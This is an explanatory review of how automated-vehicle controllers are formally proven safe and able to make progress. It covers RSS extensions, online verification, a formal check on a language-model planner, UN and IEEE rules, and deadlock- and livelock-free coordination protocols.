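The main example is a car that must cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a given point. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original RSS rules are not enough for this. A car can keep every safe distance and still drive past the point where it should have stopped.

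To see how the backward method works, suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², and has to change lanes twice, taking four seconds each time. It needs 50 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least 50 metres before the point. Each lane change takes 80 metres, so the first must begin at least 210 metres before the point. If only 200 metres remain, the car has to slow down first. Under the real rule, the car must also keep a safe distance from other cars in each lane, so the rule must specify when to brake, cruise or accelerate to reach a suitable gap.

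Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* that the pull-over rule guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place only if the other cars keep a constant speed. This is a much stronger assumption than that of ordinary RSS, which allows them to brake at any rate up to b_max. Eberhart and colleagues therefore combine the two rules. The car follows the pull-over rule while the others hold their speed, and falls back on ordinary RSS if they don't. In that case it may miss its stopping place but still avoids collisions under the usual assumptions. The researchers prove both the stronger guarantee and this weaker one.

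Junctions are harder because either car may reach the crossing first, and each may react to the other. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) mention earlier tests in which a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection even though a software library of RSS rules was protecting it. They attribute this to the library using essentially the rule for following another car.

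They analyse a car in left-hand traffic that turns right across the path of one oncoming car. The model counts it as a collision if both cars are in the collision zone, the area where their paths overlap, at the same time, even if they do not touch. The turning car always responds by braking as hard as it can after the response time. They ask from which positions and speeds this response is safe.

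Braking is not always safe for a turning car, because it might stop in the zone where the two cars' paths cross. With the example values that Haydon and colleagues use, a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 9 m/s needs about 11 metres to stop. If the zone begins 8 metres ahead, the car stops almost 3 metres inside it. Its safety then depends on the oncoming driver. In the model, that driver may at first do anything within fixed limits, but must brake within the response time after the turning car enters the zone. The model also assumes that both cars keep to their lanes and that no other vehicle affects them.

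A program finds the safe starting conditions by working backwards. It marks every state with both cars in the zone as forbidden, then calculates what must be true at each earlier stage to avoid ending up there. To cover everything the oncoming car might do, it tracks the fastest and slowest possible versions of that car. The calculation took a couple of minutes, and the researchers supplied some simple facts by hand. It relies on about a thousand lines of their own code and on two large mathematical programs, so an error in any of these could affect the result. A proof assistant that checks each step would reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted.

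Haydon and colleagues then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations of the oncoming car, making 23,328 runs. The rule classed 2,296 combinations as safe, and none of them led to a collision. Of the 620 it rejected, 558 produced at least one collision and 62 produced none. The rule is therefore not much stricter than necessary, at least for this response. Some of the 62 may still be dangerous, because the oncoming car kept the same acceleration throughout each run until it had to brake, while the rule allows for its acceleration to change.

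A rejected combination may also be safe with a different response, such as accelerating to clear the crossing before the other car arrives. Haydon and colleagues suggest analysing each response separately and building a catalogue. A car would then choose a response whose condition is true. A 2025 paper, *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, automates the analysis for a much simpler case. Its software took 0.12 seconds to find the condition for safety in a basic model of lane changes among any number of cars. The gap that a car requires before changing lanes must be at least as large as the safe distance it has to keep afterwards.

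## Which behaviour of others may a controller rule out, and who decides?

Other road users could force a collision if they were free to do anything, so every safety proof rules out some of their behaviour. Some proofs rule out only what tyres and brakes make impossible, while others assume that the other driver will obey the law or even help avoid a collision. The more behaviour a proof rules out, the more ways other people can make it inapplicable.

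### From physical limits to cooperation

Suppose two cars drive side by side at the speed limit of 30 m/s on a motorway with two lanes in the same direction. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres wide. The table shows where the centre of the neighbouring car could be two seconds later, compared with where it would be if it kept its speed and direction.

| What the controller assumes | Position along the road | Position across the road | Area |
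|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits only: up to 10 m/s² in any direction | Up to 20 m ahead or behind | Up to 20 m to either side | 1,257 m² |
| Reasonable behaviour: braking up to 8 m/s², accelerating up to 2 m/s², sideways speed up to 1 m/s | 16 m behind to 4 m ahead | Up to 2 m to either side | 80 m² |
| Traffic law as well: no speeding, and no lane change into an occupied space | 16 m behind to level | Up to 0.85 m to either side | 27 m² |
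| Cooperation as well: the neighbour has agreed to slow down at 1 to 2 m/s² | 2 to 4 m behind | Up to 0.85 m to either side | 3.4 m² |

If the controller assumes only physical limits, the own vehicle is well inside the neighbour's reachable set, which is a circle. A collision is also possible in the second row, because the neighbour's side could be 2.9 metres from the middle of its lane and the own vehicle's nearest side is only 2.6 metres from that line. From the third row on, the two cars cannot touch as long as the own vehicle stays in the middle of its own lane. In the fourth row, the own vehicle can plan to move in front of the neighbour once the gap has opened.

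Most theorems in the earlier sections belong in the second row, because they assume little more than that the leader brakes no harder than b_max. The RSS theorem that no collision occurs if everyone follows the RSS rules belongs in the third row, with those rules in place of traffic law. Platzer's lane-change example, in which a car relies on others to make room, belongs in the fourth.

Assumptions about physical limits fail only if the engineers have misjudged the tyres or the road. Drivers can exceed a limit such as b_max but seldom have reason to. They break traffic law much more often. Cooperation can fail even if everyone means well, because a driver who has not noticed the own vehicle cannot make room for it.

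### Checking every plan before driving it

Matthias Althoff, who also worked on the safe-distance checker of Rizaldi and colleagues, has developed a method based on the third row with Markus Koschi, Christian Pek and others in Munich. Instead of proving one theorem about a fixed rule, the car's computer proves while driving that its next manoeuvre is safe. This is called online verification, and it works in a repeating cycle:

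1. The computer calculates every position that each road user could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds. This is a set-based prediction.
2. The car's ordinary planning software proposes a path.
3. The computer looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts after the first short stretch of that path, avoids all the predicted positions, and ends in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
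4. If it finds one in time, the car drives the first stretch. If not, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

Suppose the controlled car follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 10 metres. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the controller checks a new plan every half second. The plan is to drive on for half a second and then brake fully as the fail-safe manoeuvre, which takes 21.6 metres in total. If the leading car brakes fully at once, it stops 24.1 metres ahead of the controlled car's present position, so the controller accepts the plan.

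The leader does brake, and half a second later it is travelling at 11 m/s and the gap is 9 metres. If the own vehicle drove at full speed for another half second before braking, it would again need 21.6 metres to stop, but the leader will now stop only 16.6 metres ahead of the own vehicle's current position. The computer therefore rejects the new plan, and the own vehicle brakes as already planned. It stops 2.5 metres behind the leader.

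The proof is by induction, as in RSS. If the car has a verified fail-safe manoeuvre now, it can either carry it out or replace it with another verified one, so it always has one. Requiring each manoeuvre to end in a safe state addresses Fraichard's objection to looking only a fixed number of seconds ahead. On a motorway, that state can be either a standstill or following another vehicle at a proven safe distance.

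Set-based prediction makes it easy to change the assumptions about one road user. The computer calculates a separate set of positions for each assumption and keeps only the positions that are in every set. If a driver breaks a rule, the computer drops that rule for that driver. In the motorway scene, if the neighbour started to cross the line at 1 m/s, the computer would drop the assumption that the neighbour stays in its lane, and the set would grow from 27 to 64 m². It would not grow back to 80 m² because the assumption that the neighbour obeys the speed limit would still apply.

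The wider set helps with the next plan but cannot restore the previous guarantee. The computer checked the stored fail-safe manoeuvre on the assumption that the neighbour would stay in its lane, so the manoeuvre may now lead to a collision. The own vehicle may find a new fail-safe manoeuvre, but none is guaranteed to exist.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). They verify "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their program runs on top of existing planning software. When they tested it on critical situations they had recorded in real city traffic, the car carried out only safe manoeuvres. This held even with a planner that ignored other road users, so the safety came from the check.

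Pek and colleagues conclude that the method could drastically reduce the number of accidents. Their tests are better evidence for the design than for this forecast. The recorded road users could not react to the automated car, and the critical scenes selected for testing do not show how often drivers break the rules that the prediction relies on.

### A language model as the driver

The planner can also be a large language model. It can assess a traffic scene described in words, but it may also make up facts or get braking distances wrong. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a formal check between the language model and the car.

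The SanDRA system describes the scene in text, including the car's own speed, the lanes and the nearby cars. A language model replies with a ranked list of actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. SanDRA translates each action into a logical formula. For example, "change to the left lane" means that the car is eventually in the left lane and stays there.

SanDRA then calculates the car's reachable set, which here contains every state the car could reach while following the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other traffic. If the set becomes empty before the end of the look-ahead time, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and SanDRA tries the next one. If every action fails, or the model produces no answer in time, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

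In one test, a car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user's instruction was "drive faster". The language model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The reachable set for this action was empty after 2.4 seconds because the car ahead was in the way. The second suggestion, changing lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, slowing down and staying in the lane, passed even when SanDRA considered every possible motion of the other cars.

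But the third suggestion also failed when Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the check. The rules forbid both following too closely and braking abruptly, and the car was already so close to the one ahead that it could keep a safe distance only by braking abruptly. That left only the fail-safe stop.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to produce its suggestions. A car at 30 m/s travels 167 metres in that time. A much smaller model, which can run in the car, took 0.67 seconds, during which the car travels 20 metres.

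Lin and colleagues also tested the system in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver with no formal check. The table shows the share of runs without a collision. Each figure is based on 30 six-second runs.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SanDRA, others expected to keep their speed | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
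| The same, with traffic rules in the check | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| SanDRA, all possible motions of others | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with traffic rules in the check | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows how much the assumption matters. SanDRA checked every action against only the most likely future and still crashed in about a fifth of the runs. In lighter traffic it did worse than DiLu. When it checked the same kind of actions against all possible motions, it had no collisions.

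The simulation alone is weak evidence that the system never crashes. The two collision-free versions drove for a total of 18 minutes, and the simulated cars followed an ordinary car-following model rather than showing worst-case behaviour. The proof behind the fail-safe manoeuvre is stronger evidence.

SanDRA's check of the language model's actions is not a complete proof, because calculating the exact reachable set is generally infeasible and SanDRA uses a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but a non-empty set may still contain no path that a real car could drive. The guarantee therefore holds only if the planner then finds such a path or the car still has a fail-safe manoeuvre.

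### Who sets the limits?

Physical limits can be measured and legislatures make traffic law, but it is less clear who should decide what counts as reasonable behaviour. If each manufacturer chose its own b_max, two cars could both be "proven safe" even though one would hit a leading vehicle that the other could avoid.

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on this question, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Jack Weast, who had helped correct the RSS formula, chaired the working group. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to make in a set of common traffic situations. They include the hardest braking of a car ahead, the highest speed of a car that might be approaching, and the longest time another driver takes to respond.

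IEEE 2846 lets developers choose the values of the assumptions in their safety models. A b_max of 6 or 8 m/s² complies, as long as the model contains such a limit. This makes safety models easier to compare, because every developer has to state the same kinds of assumptions, but the standard does not determine which values are cautious enough.

UN Regulation 157 goes further for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision by the driver. According to the text published by Lexploria, a legal database, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which is almost the same as the RSS duty to evade.

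The system has to anticipate only "foreseeable" behaviour by others and avoid only "preventable" collisions. The regulation clarifies "preventable" by describing a reference driver, an imaginary competent and careful human. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the system should avoid it too. The description is in the guidance on critical traffic scenarios, Annex 3 in the amended version that MarkLines carries.

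The guidance gives values for a car that cuts in from the next lane. Cars normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the middle of their lane, so the reference driver reacts only when the other car moves farther than that. The driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver regards the situation as dangerous only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their current speeds.

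Suppose the own vehicle travels at 30 m/s, and the other car cuts in at a steady 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the reference driver starts to brake, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and 3.9 metres at full braking. The collision is therefore preventable if the other car was more than about 21 metres ahead when it left its normal range. If full braking began instantly, 6.6 metres would be enough. Most of the 21 metres allows for human delay, so a quick controller could avoid many collisions that the reference driver could not.

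The regulation also has a direct formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

w/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where w is the difference in speed. The other car must have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds by then, and it must hold its speed. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Adding the 7.2 metres that the cars close in 0.72 seconds gives 19 metres, which is close to the result for the reference driver.

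### When was a cut-in avoidable?

The amended regulation contains a second driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which the European Commission's research centre developed. The first model does nothing until the danger is clear and then brakes fully. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes earlier and more gently, then harder as the danger grows.

The model compares the gap with two pairs of distances. The first pair are the distances the follower needs to stop safely if the leader suddenly brakes hard, as in RSS. The longer one assumes that the follower brakes comfortably, and the shorter one that it brakes fully. As the gap shrinks from the longer distance to the shorter, the model's braking rises from zero to the comfortable rate. The second pair are the distances the follower needs to avoid the leader if the leader holds its speed. As the gap shrinks between these two distances, the braking rises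 from comfortable to full.

Suppose comfortable braking is 4 m/s², full braking is 6 m/s², the leader may brake at 7 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.75 seconds. For the same cut-in at 30 and 20 m/s, with no added margin, the first pair of distances is about 106 and 69 metres and the second is 20 and 16 metres. So if the other car cuts in 40 metres ahead, the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes comfortably after its reaction time. The reference driver does nothing yet, because at a closing speed of 10 m/s a collision is four seconds away.

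RSS treats this cut-in differently. In setting B from the earlier sections, the safe distance is about 70 metres, so the other car should not move over with a gap of only 40. If the cars collide, the driver who cut in broke a rule. The same is true if the gap is 25 metres, but the reference driver could avoid that collision, so Regulation 157 requires an automated system to avoid it too. A crash can therefore be the other driver's fault even if a careful driver could have avoided it.

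RSS can also be used to answer the second question, by simulating a driver that brakes as RSS requires and checking whether it still crashes. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with all three models in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a program to steer a simulated car into conflict with an automated one, aiming for collisions that a careful driver would have avoided. If the automated car crashes and the reference model does not, they attribute the collision to the automated car.

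On a set of recorded city traffic, the three models gave these results for the collisions that the program produced:

| Reference model | Collisions attributed to the automated car |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 88.7% |
| Japanese model of a careful driver | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None | 2.2% |

The Japanese model, the reference driver with the fixed delays, avoids the fewest collisions, so the automated car is found at fault least often when this model is the standard. RSS avoids the most, probably because an RSS driver starts braking as soon as the distance is unsafe, rather than when a collision is imminent.

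In the remaining 24% of the collisions, at least one model would have crashed and at least one would not, so the choice of model decides whether these collisions count as failures of the automated car. Xiao and colleagues treat the Fuzzy Safety Model as the main standard, because it is part of Regulation 157 and varies how hard it brakes, and RSS and the Japanese model as cross-checks.

The percentages come from a program that Xiao and colleagues designed to produce avoidable collisions, so they do not describe ordinary traffic. The program's share of avoidable collisions was about twice that of the best earlier program they tested. In recorded traffic from Chinese highways, without retraining, the share under the Fuzzy Safety Model was 76.4%, but at German roundabouts it was 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model that can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision when cars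 approach from the side. A careful human could also steer, so some collisions that the models class as unavoidable may be avoidable.

### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to two treaties on vehicle standards. The two versions contain the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

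Neither version became binding everywhere on that day. According to the United Nations notice (2026), Regulation 185 counts as adopted only if the treaty's members do not block it within six months. For the other version, each country is expected to adopt all or part of the text into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot, according to the US road safety regulator's notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026).

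An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that the system must avoid collisions and not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or anyone else. AUTOCRYPT describes the goal as preventing deaths and injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which are the same two conditions as in Regulation 157.

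GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary in a database of vehicle regulations, lists the main requirements of the official proposal for the global regulation (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139). The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after it goes on sale. The manufacturer must also present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The summary does not mention RSS or any other formal model.

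A proposal for the official guidance suggests that this is deliberate. The proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply the concept, may combine several approaches, and should not presume that any one is better. A safety case could therefore include any of these: a proof based on RSS, a comparison with a reference driver, or a comparison with crash data.

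This leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer, subject to the authority that examines the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, also notes that the rules do not set a single measure of performance. The rules can therefore apply to any kind of vehicle and road, whereas the exact values in Regulation 157 suit lane-keeping on motorways. The disadvantage is that a manufacturer may be able to choose the model that makes its car look best, unless the authority asks for results from others too. Xiao and colleagues found that three respectable models disagreed about a quarter of the crashes.

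The European Union had already chosen more specific rules for fully automated vehicles. According to one of its recitals, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the parameters for traffic scenarios. The global rules do include some detail about what to expect of others. Negotiation notes recorded by GlobalAutoRegs refer to a table of behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and for animals, at least, a controller cannot rely on traffic law.

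During the negotiations, several participants argued that a collision is not in itself a breach of the rules. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, was to remove "collision" from the examples of failure to meet the requirements. The reasons given are that other people cause some collisions and that some are unavoidable, such as a collision with a road user who suddenly appears. RSS likewise distinguishes being in a collision from being responsible for it.

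The engineering association SAE proposed that manufacturers analyse the root cause of every collision during road testing before approval, and show that they have dealt with any part the automated system played in it, as GlobalAutoRegs records. Such analysis is easier for a controller with explicit rules, because an investigator can check which assumption failed. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan raised concerns in October 2026 that when a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, its reasoning is hard to see and accidents are hard to reproduce and explain.

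The draft also had a separate requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, so a manufacturer cannot comply simply by programming its car to assume the worst about all other road users and stop whenever their behaviour is uncertain. The United Kingdom proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to clarify that normal interaction is allowed. For example, an automated car may join a motorway from a slip road even if others have to adjust their speed.

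## Can rules shared by all vehicles guarantee progress as well as safety?

A controller that kept every car parked would satisfy the safety theorems in the earlier sections, but it would not guarantee progress, the property that every vehicle eventually reaches its destination. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to their own safety proof in *Rules of the Road* and answer it with a second theorem, about progress, that has no counterpart in RSS.

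### Safe but stuck

Progress is harder to prove than safety. If a controller is unsafe, a finite stretch of driving can show it by ending in a collision, but no finite stretch can show that a waiting car will never arrive, because the car might set off a minute later. The invariant "no two cars touch" guarantees safety but not progress, since it also holds throughout a traffic jam that never clears. A proof of progress has to show that some quantity, such as the number of cars ahead, keeps decreasing.

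The simplest failure is deadlock, in which each vehicle in a group waits for another. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction, and the rule is to give way to the car on the right. Every driver has a car on the right, so all four wait. They obey the rule and are safe, but none ever moves.

Human drivers usually solve this with a wave of the hand. Software needs a rule about who goes first, and all four cars have to use the same one. If each manufacturer chose its own sensible rule, two cars might set off at once, or none might.

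### Social laws

Computer scientists call such shared rules social laws, an idea that goes back to Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz. As Cai and colleagues describe it, a social law binds every agent in a system to secure some property of the whole, such as safety or progress, and should restrict them as little as possible. Driving on the left is an everyday example, and driving on the right would work just as well as long as everyone did it.

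Shoham and Tennenholtz showed in 1995 that finding good social laws is NP-complete in general. This means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The number of possible laws grows very fast with the number of states and actions. If an agent can be in 20 states and has three possible actions in each, a law has to allow or forbid each of 60 combinations, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible laws, or more than a billion billion.

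This result concerns automatic search in arbitrary systems. People can still design a law for one particular system and prove that it works. Roads make this easier because their lanes, directions and junctions already suggest who should go first.

### Turns, reserve plans and tokens

Cai and colleagues designed a protocol for cars on a grid of squares. Time passes in steps, and each car occupies one square between moves. Every junction has traffic lights, and a road has at most two lanes in each direction. Nearby cars exchange their positions, speeds and intentions without errors.

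In each step, a car goes through the following procedure:

1. It chooses the action it would like to take. A ranked list of ten requirements guides the choice, with safety and traffic law above progress.
2. It waits for its turn. On the same side of a road, cars ahead act before cars behind, and cars that are level act at the same time. Cars on different roads have no order between them.
3. If it wants to change lanes and this conflicts with what a car beside or behind it intends, it sends that car a request.
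4. The cars in the conflict compare tokens. A car gains one token for each step in which it makes no progress towards its destination, and goes back to zero when it does. The car with the most tokens wins, and identity numbers settle ties.
5. The winner may change lanes if this is safe. A car that received a request and lost has to brake.

The turn order needs no central computer, because each car only compares its position along the road with its neighbours' positions. These comparisons can never form a circle, since that would put a car ahead of itself. The four cars at the crossroads got stuck because the rule of giving way to the right does allow a circle.

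Safety comes from a plan that each car always keeps in reserve, which is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops. A car may take an action only if every car's reserve plan, including its own, is still safe afterwards. Even a car that has won a conflict may not change lanes if the car behind could not stop in time by braking fully.

The reserve plan is like the stored fail-safe manoeuvre in online verification, except that a car in this protocol also protects its neighbours' plans.

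By the safety theorem, no two cars ever occupy the same square if every car starts on its own square with a safe reserve plan and all cars follow the protocol. The invariant is that every car has a safe reserve plan. If this holds at the start of a step, every car has at least one permitted action, which is to carry out its plan. The invariant then still holds at the next step, whichever permitted actions the cars choose.

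### Why everyone eventually arrives

The tokens prevent a car from waiting forever while others overtake it. Suppose a car has reached the last square from which it can move into the lane for its exit, and the car beside it has more tokens. The other car goes first, and its token count drops to zero. Any car that replaces it has just moved forward, so that car also has zero tokens. The waiting car gains a token at every step, so it eventually has the most.

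Cai and colleagues use this in a proof that works backwards from the destinations. The car nearest to its destination can always get there because nothing blocks it. Once it leaves the road, the next car can move up, and so on to the back of the queue. A road that leads to a junction empties in the same way, as long as the road beyond has room and the lights keep changing.

This argument goes through the roads one at a time, so it works only if they can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. The streets around a city block can't be ordered this way. Cars driving round the block can fill all four streets, and then each car waits for the one in front to move.

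The progress theorem therefore requires "sparse traffic". If M is the number of squares in the smallest loop of the network, not counting squares inside junctions, the number of cars N must satisfy

N < M − 1

Even if all the cars ended up in that loop, the loop would have a gap, and the car behind the gap could move into it. The gap would then travel backwards round the loop until every car had moved.

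The condition is very strict because N counts all the cars in the network. If the smallest block has 40 squares around it, the theorem covers at most 38 cars, however many blocks the city has. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative. Meeting it guarantees progress, but traffic can often keep moving without it.

Simulations of the protocol used more cars than the condition allows, on a straight road and two city grids. No collisions or deadlocks occurred in 100 runs of 250 steps on each map. On average, 77% of the cars on the straight road reached their destination by the end of the run, compared with 36% on the small grid and 43% on the large one.

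The low percentages do not contradict the theorem. New cars kept entering, so some had little time to arrive, and the theorem doesn't limit how long a trip can take. But the simulations are only weak evidence of progress in heavy traffic, because a jam might take longer than 250 steps to form.

### A separate space for each car

Cars can also avoid one another without taking turns if each has its own piece of road. In the scheme of Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a central program assigns each car a "free space", which is a stretch of the route ahead of it. The scheme rests on two contracts:

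- **The car's contract.** If the car can stop inside its free space at the start of a cycle, it drives so that it can still do so at the end.
- **The coordinator's contract.** If no two free spaces overlap at the start of a cycle, the coordinator assigns new ones that don't overlap either. It never takes back space that a car has not yet used.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s with 30 metres of free space ahead. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and a cycle lasts one second. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 11 metres and reaches 12 m/s, from which it needs another 18 metres to stop. It may accelerate because the total is only 29 metres. If the coordinator then gives it no more space, the car has to brake, and it stops one metre before the end of its free space.

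Each contract relies on the other. Together they preserve the invariant that the free spaces are separate and every car can stop inside its own, so no collision can occur, however many cars there are.

The only progress property Bozga and Sifakis prove is that at least one vehicle is always moving. This is much weaker than Cai and colleagues' theorem, because it allows one car to circle a block forever while all the others wait. Traffic rules alone do not guarantee even this, since cars can fill a roundabout so that none can reach its exit while all the others wait to enter.

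The coordinator can prevent this by limiting the number of cars on each loop. Suppose a ring road has four junctions joined by four 20-metre stretches, and each car needs 6 metres. One car can block a junction and three can fill a stretch, so it takes 4 + 12 = 16 cars to block the ring. The theorem holds if the coordinator keeps the number of cars on every loop below a limit set just under the number that would block it. A large city can therefore hold many more cars than under the sparse-traffic condition, but someone has to monitor the whole network.

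### Doing without a coordinator

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, remove the central program. Each car works out its own free space from the traffic rules and from what it can see. They reduce driving to three kinds of situation, each with its own control policy:

- On an open road, the free space ends no later than the car ahead.
- At a merge, the free space at first ends at the give-way sign. Once the car has clearance, it extends into the main road.
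- At a crossing, the free space at first ends at the sign, stop line or traffic light. Once the car has clearance, it extends to the other side.

In each situation, speed limits can shorten the free space further, because a car should have no more space than it needs to stop from the permitted speed.

At a give-way sign, the car gets clearance if an approaching vehicle could still stop after the car has crossed. If the crossing takes t seconds, the speed limit on the main road is V, and a vehicle needs a distance B(V) to stop from that speed, the nearest approaching vehicle must be at least

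Vt + B(V)

away. With a crossing time of five seconds, a limit of 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², this is 75 + 22.5 = 97.5 metres.

The car also has to allow for vehicles it can't see, so the policy assumes that one is always just beyond the edge of the visible area, travelling at the speed limit. In the example, a car that can see 100 metres of the main road may cross if that stretch is empty.

By the main theorem, a car that drives safely in each kind of situation also drives safely on any route made up of them. This depends on the car switching safely from one policy to another. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a stretch of ordinary road separates any two junctions or merges, so a car deals with only one at a time and always returns to the open-road policy in between. When a new sign comes into view, the car can stop before reaching it, because it was already able to stop within the distance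 it could see.

The last step requires that the farthest visible point never moves backwards. Fog drifting across the road would violate this assumption. The proof also requires every driver to obey the speed limits and priority rules.

The open-road policy requires less of the car ahead than RSS does. The follower counts only the space up to the leader's current position as free, so it can stop without a collision even if the leader stops instantly. This requires a longer gap than RSS does. In setting A from the earlier sections, with both cars at 30 m/s, the gap is twice what the RSS invariant requires.

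The theorem covers safety but not progress, and the policies can leave a car waiting forever. Suppose a hedge limits the view at the give-way sign to 80 metres, and a car that has stopped there needs five seconds to cross. The imagined vehicle just out of view is always too close, so the car will never set off, even if the main road is empty.

Traffic lights can cause the same problem. The policy lets a car enter on green only if it could still clear the junction were the light to change immediately. Three seconds of yellow followed by two seconds of red in all directions would give it five seconds to do so. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² covers 25 metres in that time, so it would never enter a 30-metre junction, however long the light stayed green.

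At a junction where every road has a stop sign, the car that stopped first goes first. Bozga and Sifakis exclude the case where two cars stop at exactly the same time and could block each other. They suggest adding a fixed order of priority between the roads, which serves the same purpose as the identity numbers in the protocol of Cai and colleagues.

### Claiming a lane before using it

Cars can also get stuck while they are moving. Two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and keep blocking each other. Computer scientists call it livelock when everyone keeps acting but nobody makes progress. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, found this fault in a lane-change controller that other researchers had already shown to be safe.

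Multi-lane Spatial Logic is a language for describing which car occupies which part of which lane. It leaves out engines and brakes and treats each car as a block of space, long enough to include its braking distance. A car's "reservation" is the space it occupies now. A "claim" is space it would like to occupy, rather like switching on the indicator. The safety condition for the own vehicle is

¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

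No other car's reservation overlaps the ego vehicle's reservation anywhere in view. Overlapping claims are allowed briefly, because no car has moved yet.

To change lanes, a car first claims a space in the next lane. If the claim overlaps with another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws it. Otherwise, it turns the claim into a reservation, moves over while holding space in both lanes, and then gives up its space in the old lane.

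Schwammberger checked this controller with UPPAAL, a program that explores every possible course of events in a model. The model had four lanes and three cars travelling at the same constant speed. Cars A and B were almost level, with one empty lane between them that both could claim. Car E was well ahead and had plenty of room. UPPAAL confirmed that no reservations ever overlapped, but also found two ways cars could fail to change lanes.

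In the first case, A and B claimed the middle lane and withdrew their claims infinitely often without any time passing, so E never got a chance to act. This is impossible on a real road, but a model allows it unless something rules it out. Once each car had to hold a claim for a fixed time before acting on it, E could always change lanes.

The second failure could happen on a real road. A and B endlessly claimed the middle lane at the same time, noticed the conflict and withdrew. Schwammberger added a variable wait of one to four time units after each withdrawal. With this change, UPPAAL confirmed that A and B both eventually change lanes.

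The model probably prevents two cars from repeatedly choosing equal waiting times, because its cars act one after another, even at the same instant. The first car to withdraw has to stay out for at least one unit of time, so the second finds the lane free. Two real cars that withdrew at exactly the same moment would not have this ordering, so they would still need a tie-break.

The new controller does not guarantee fairness, because one car may get priority far more often than the other. Cai and colleagues prevent this with tokens that count how long each car has waited.

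The method also checks only particular traffic scenes. With three cars, UPPAAL took less than 2.7 seconds to confirm that a given car eventually changes lanes. With four it took 1,025 seconds, and with five it had not finished after a day. Cai and colleagues' theorem covers any number of cars that satisfies its condition, because people worked out the induction in its proof.

*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) extends a city-street version of the logic to include human-driven cars, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic signs. The paper uses it to express rules from the British Highway Code, such as waiting at a stop sign until there is a safe gap. An earlier translation of the same rules into temporal logic could express "until" but not how much space a safe gap needs.

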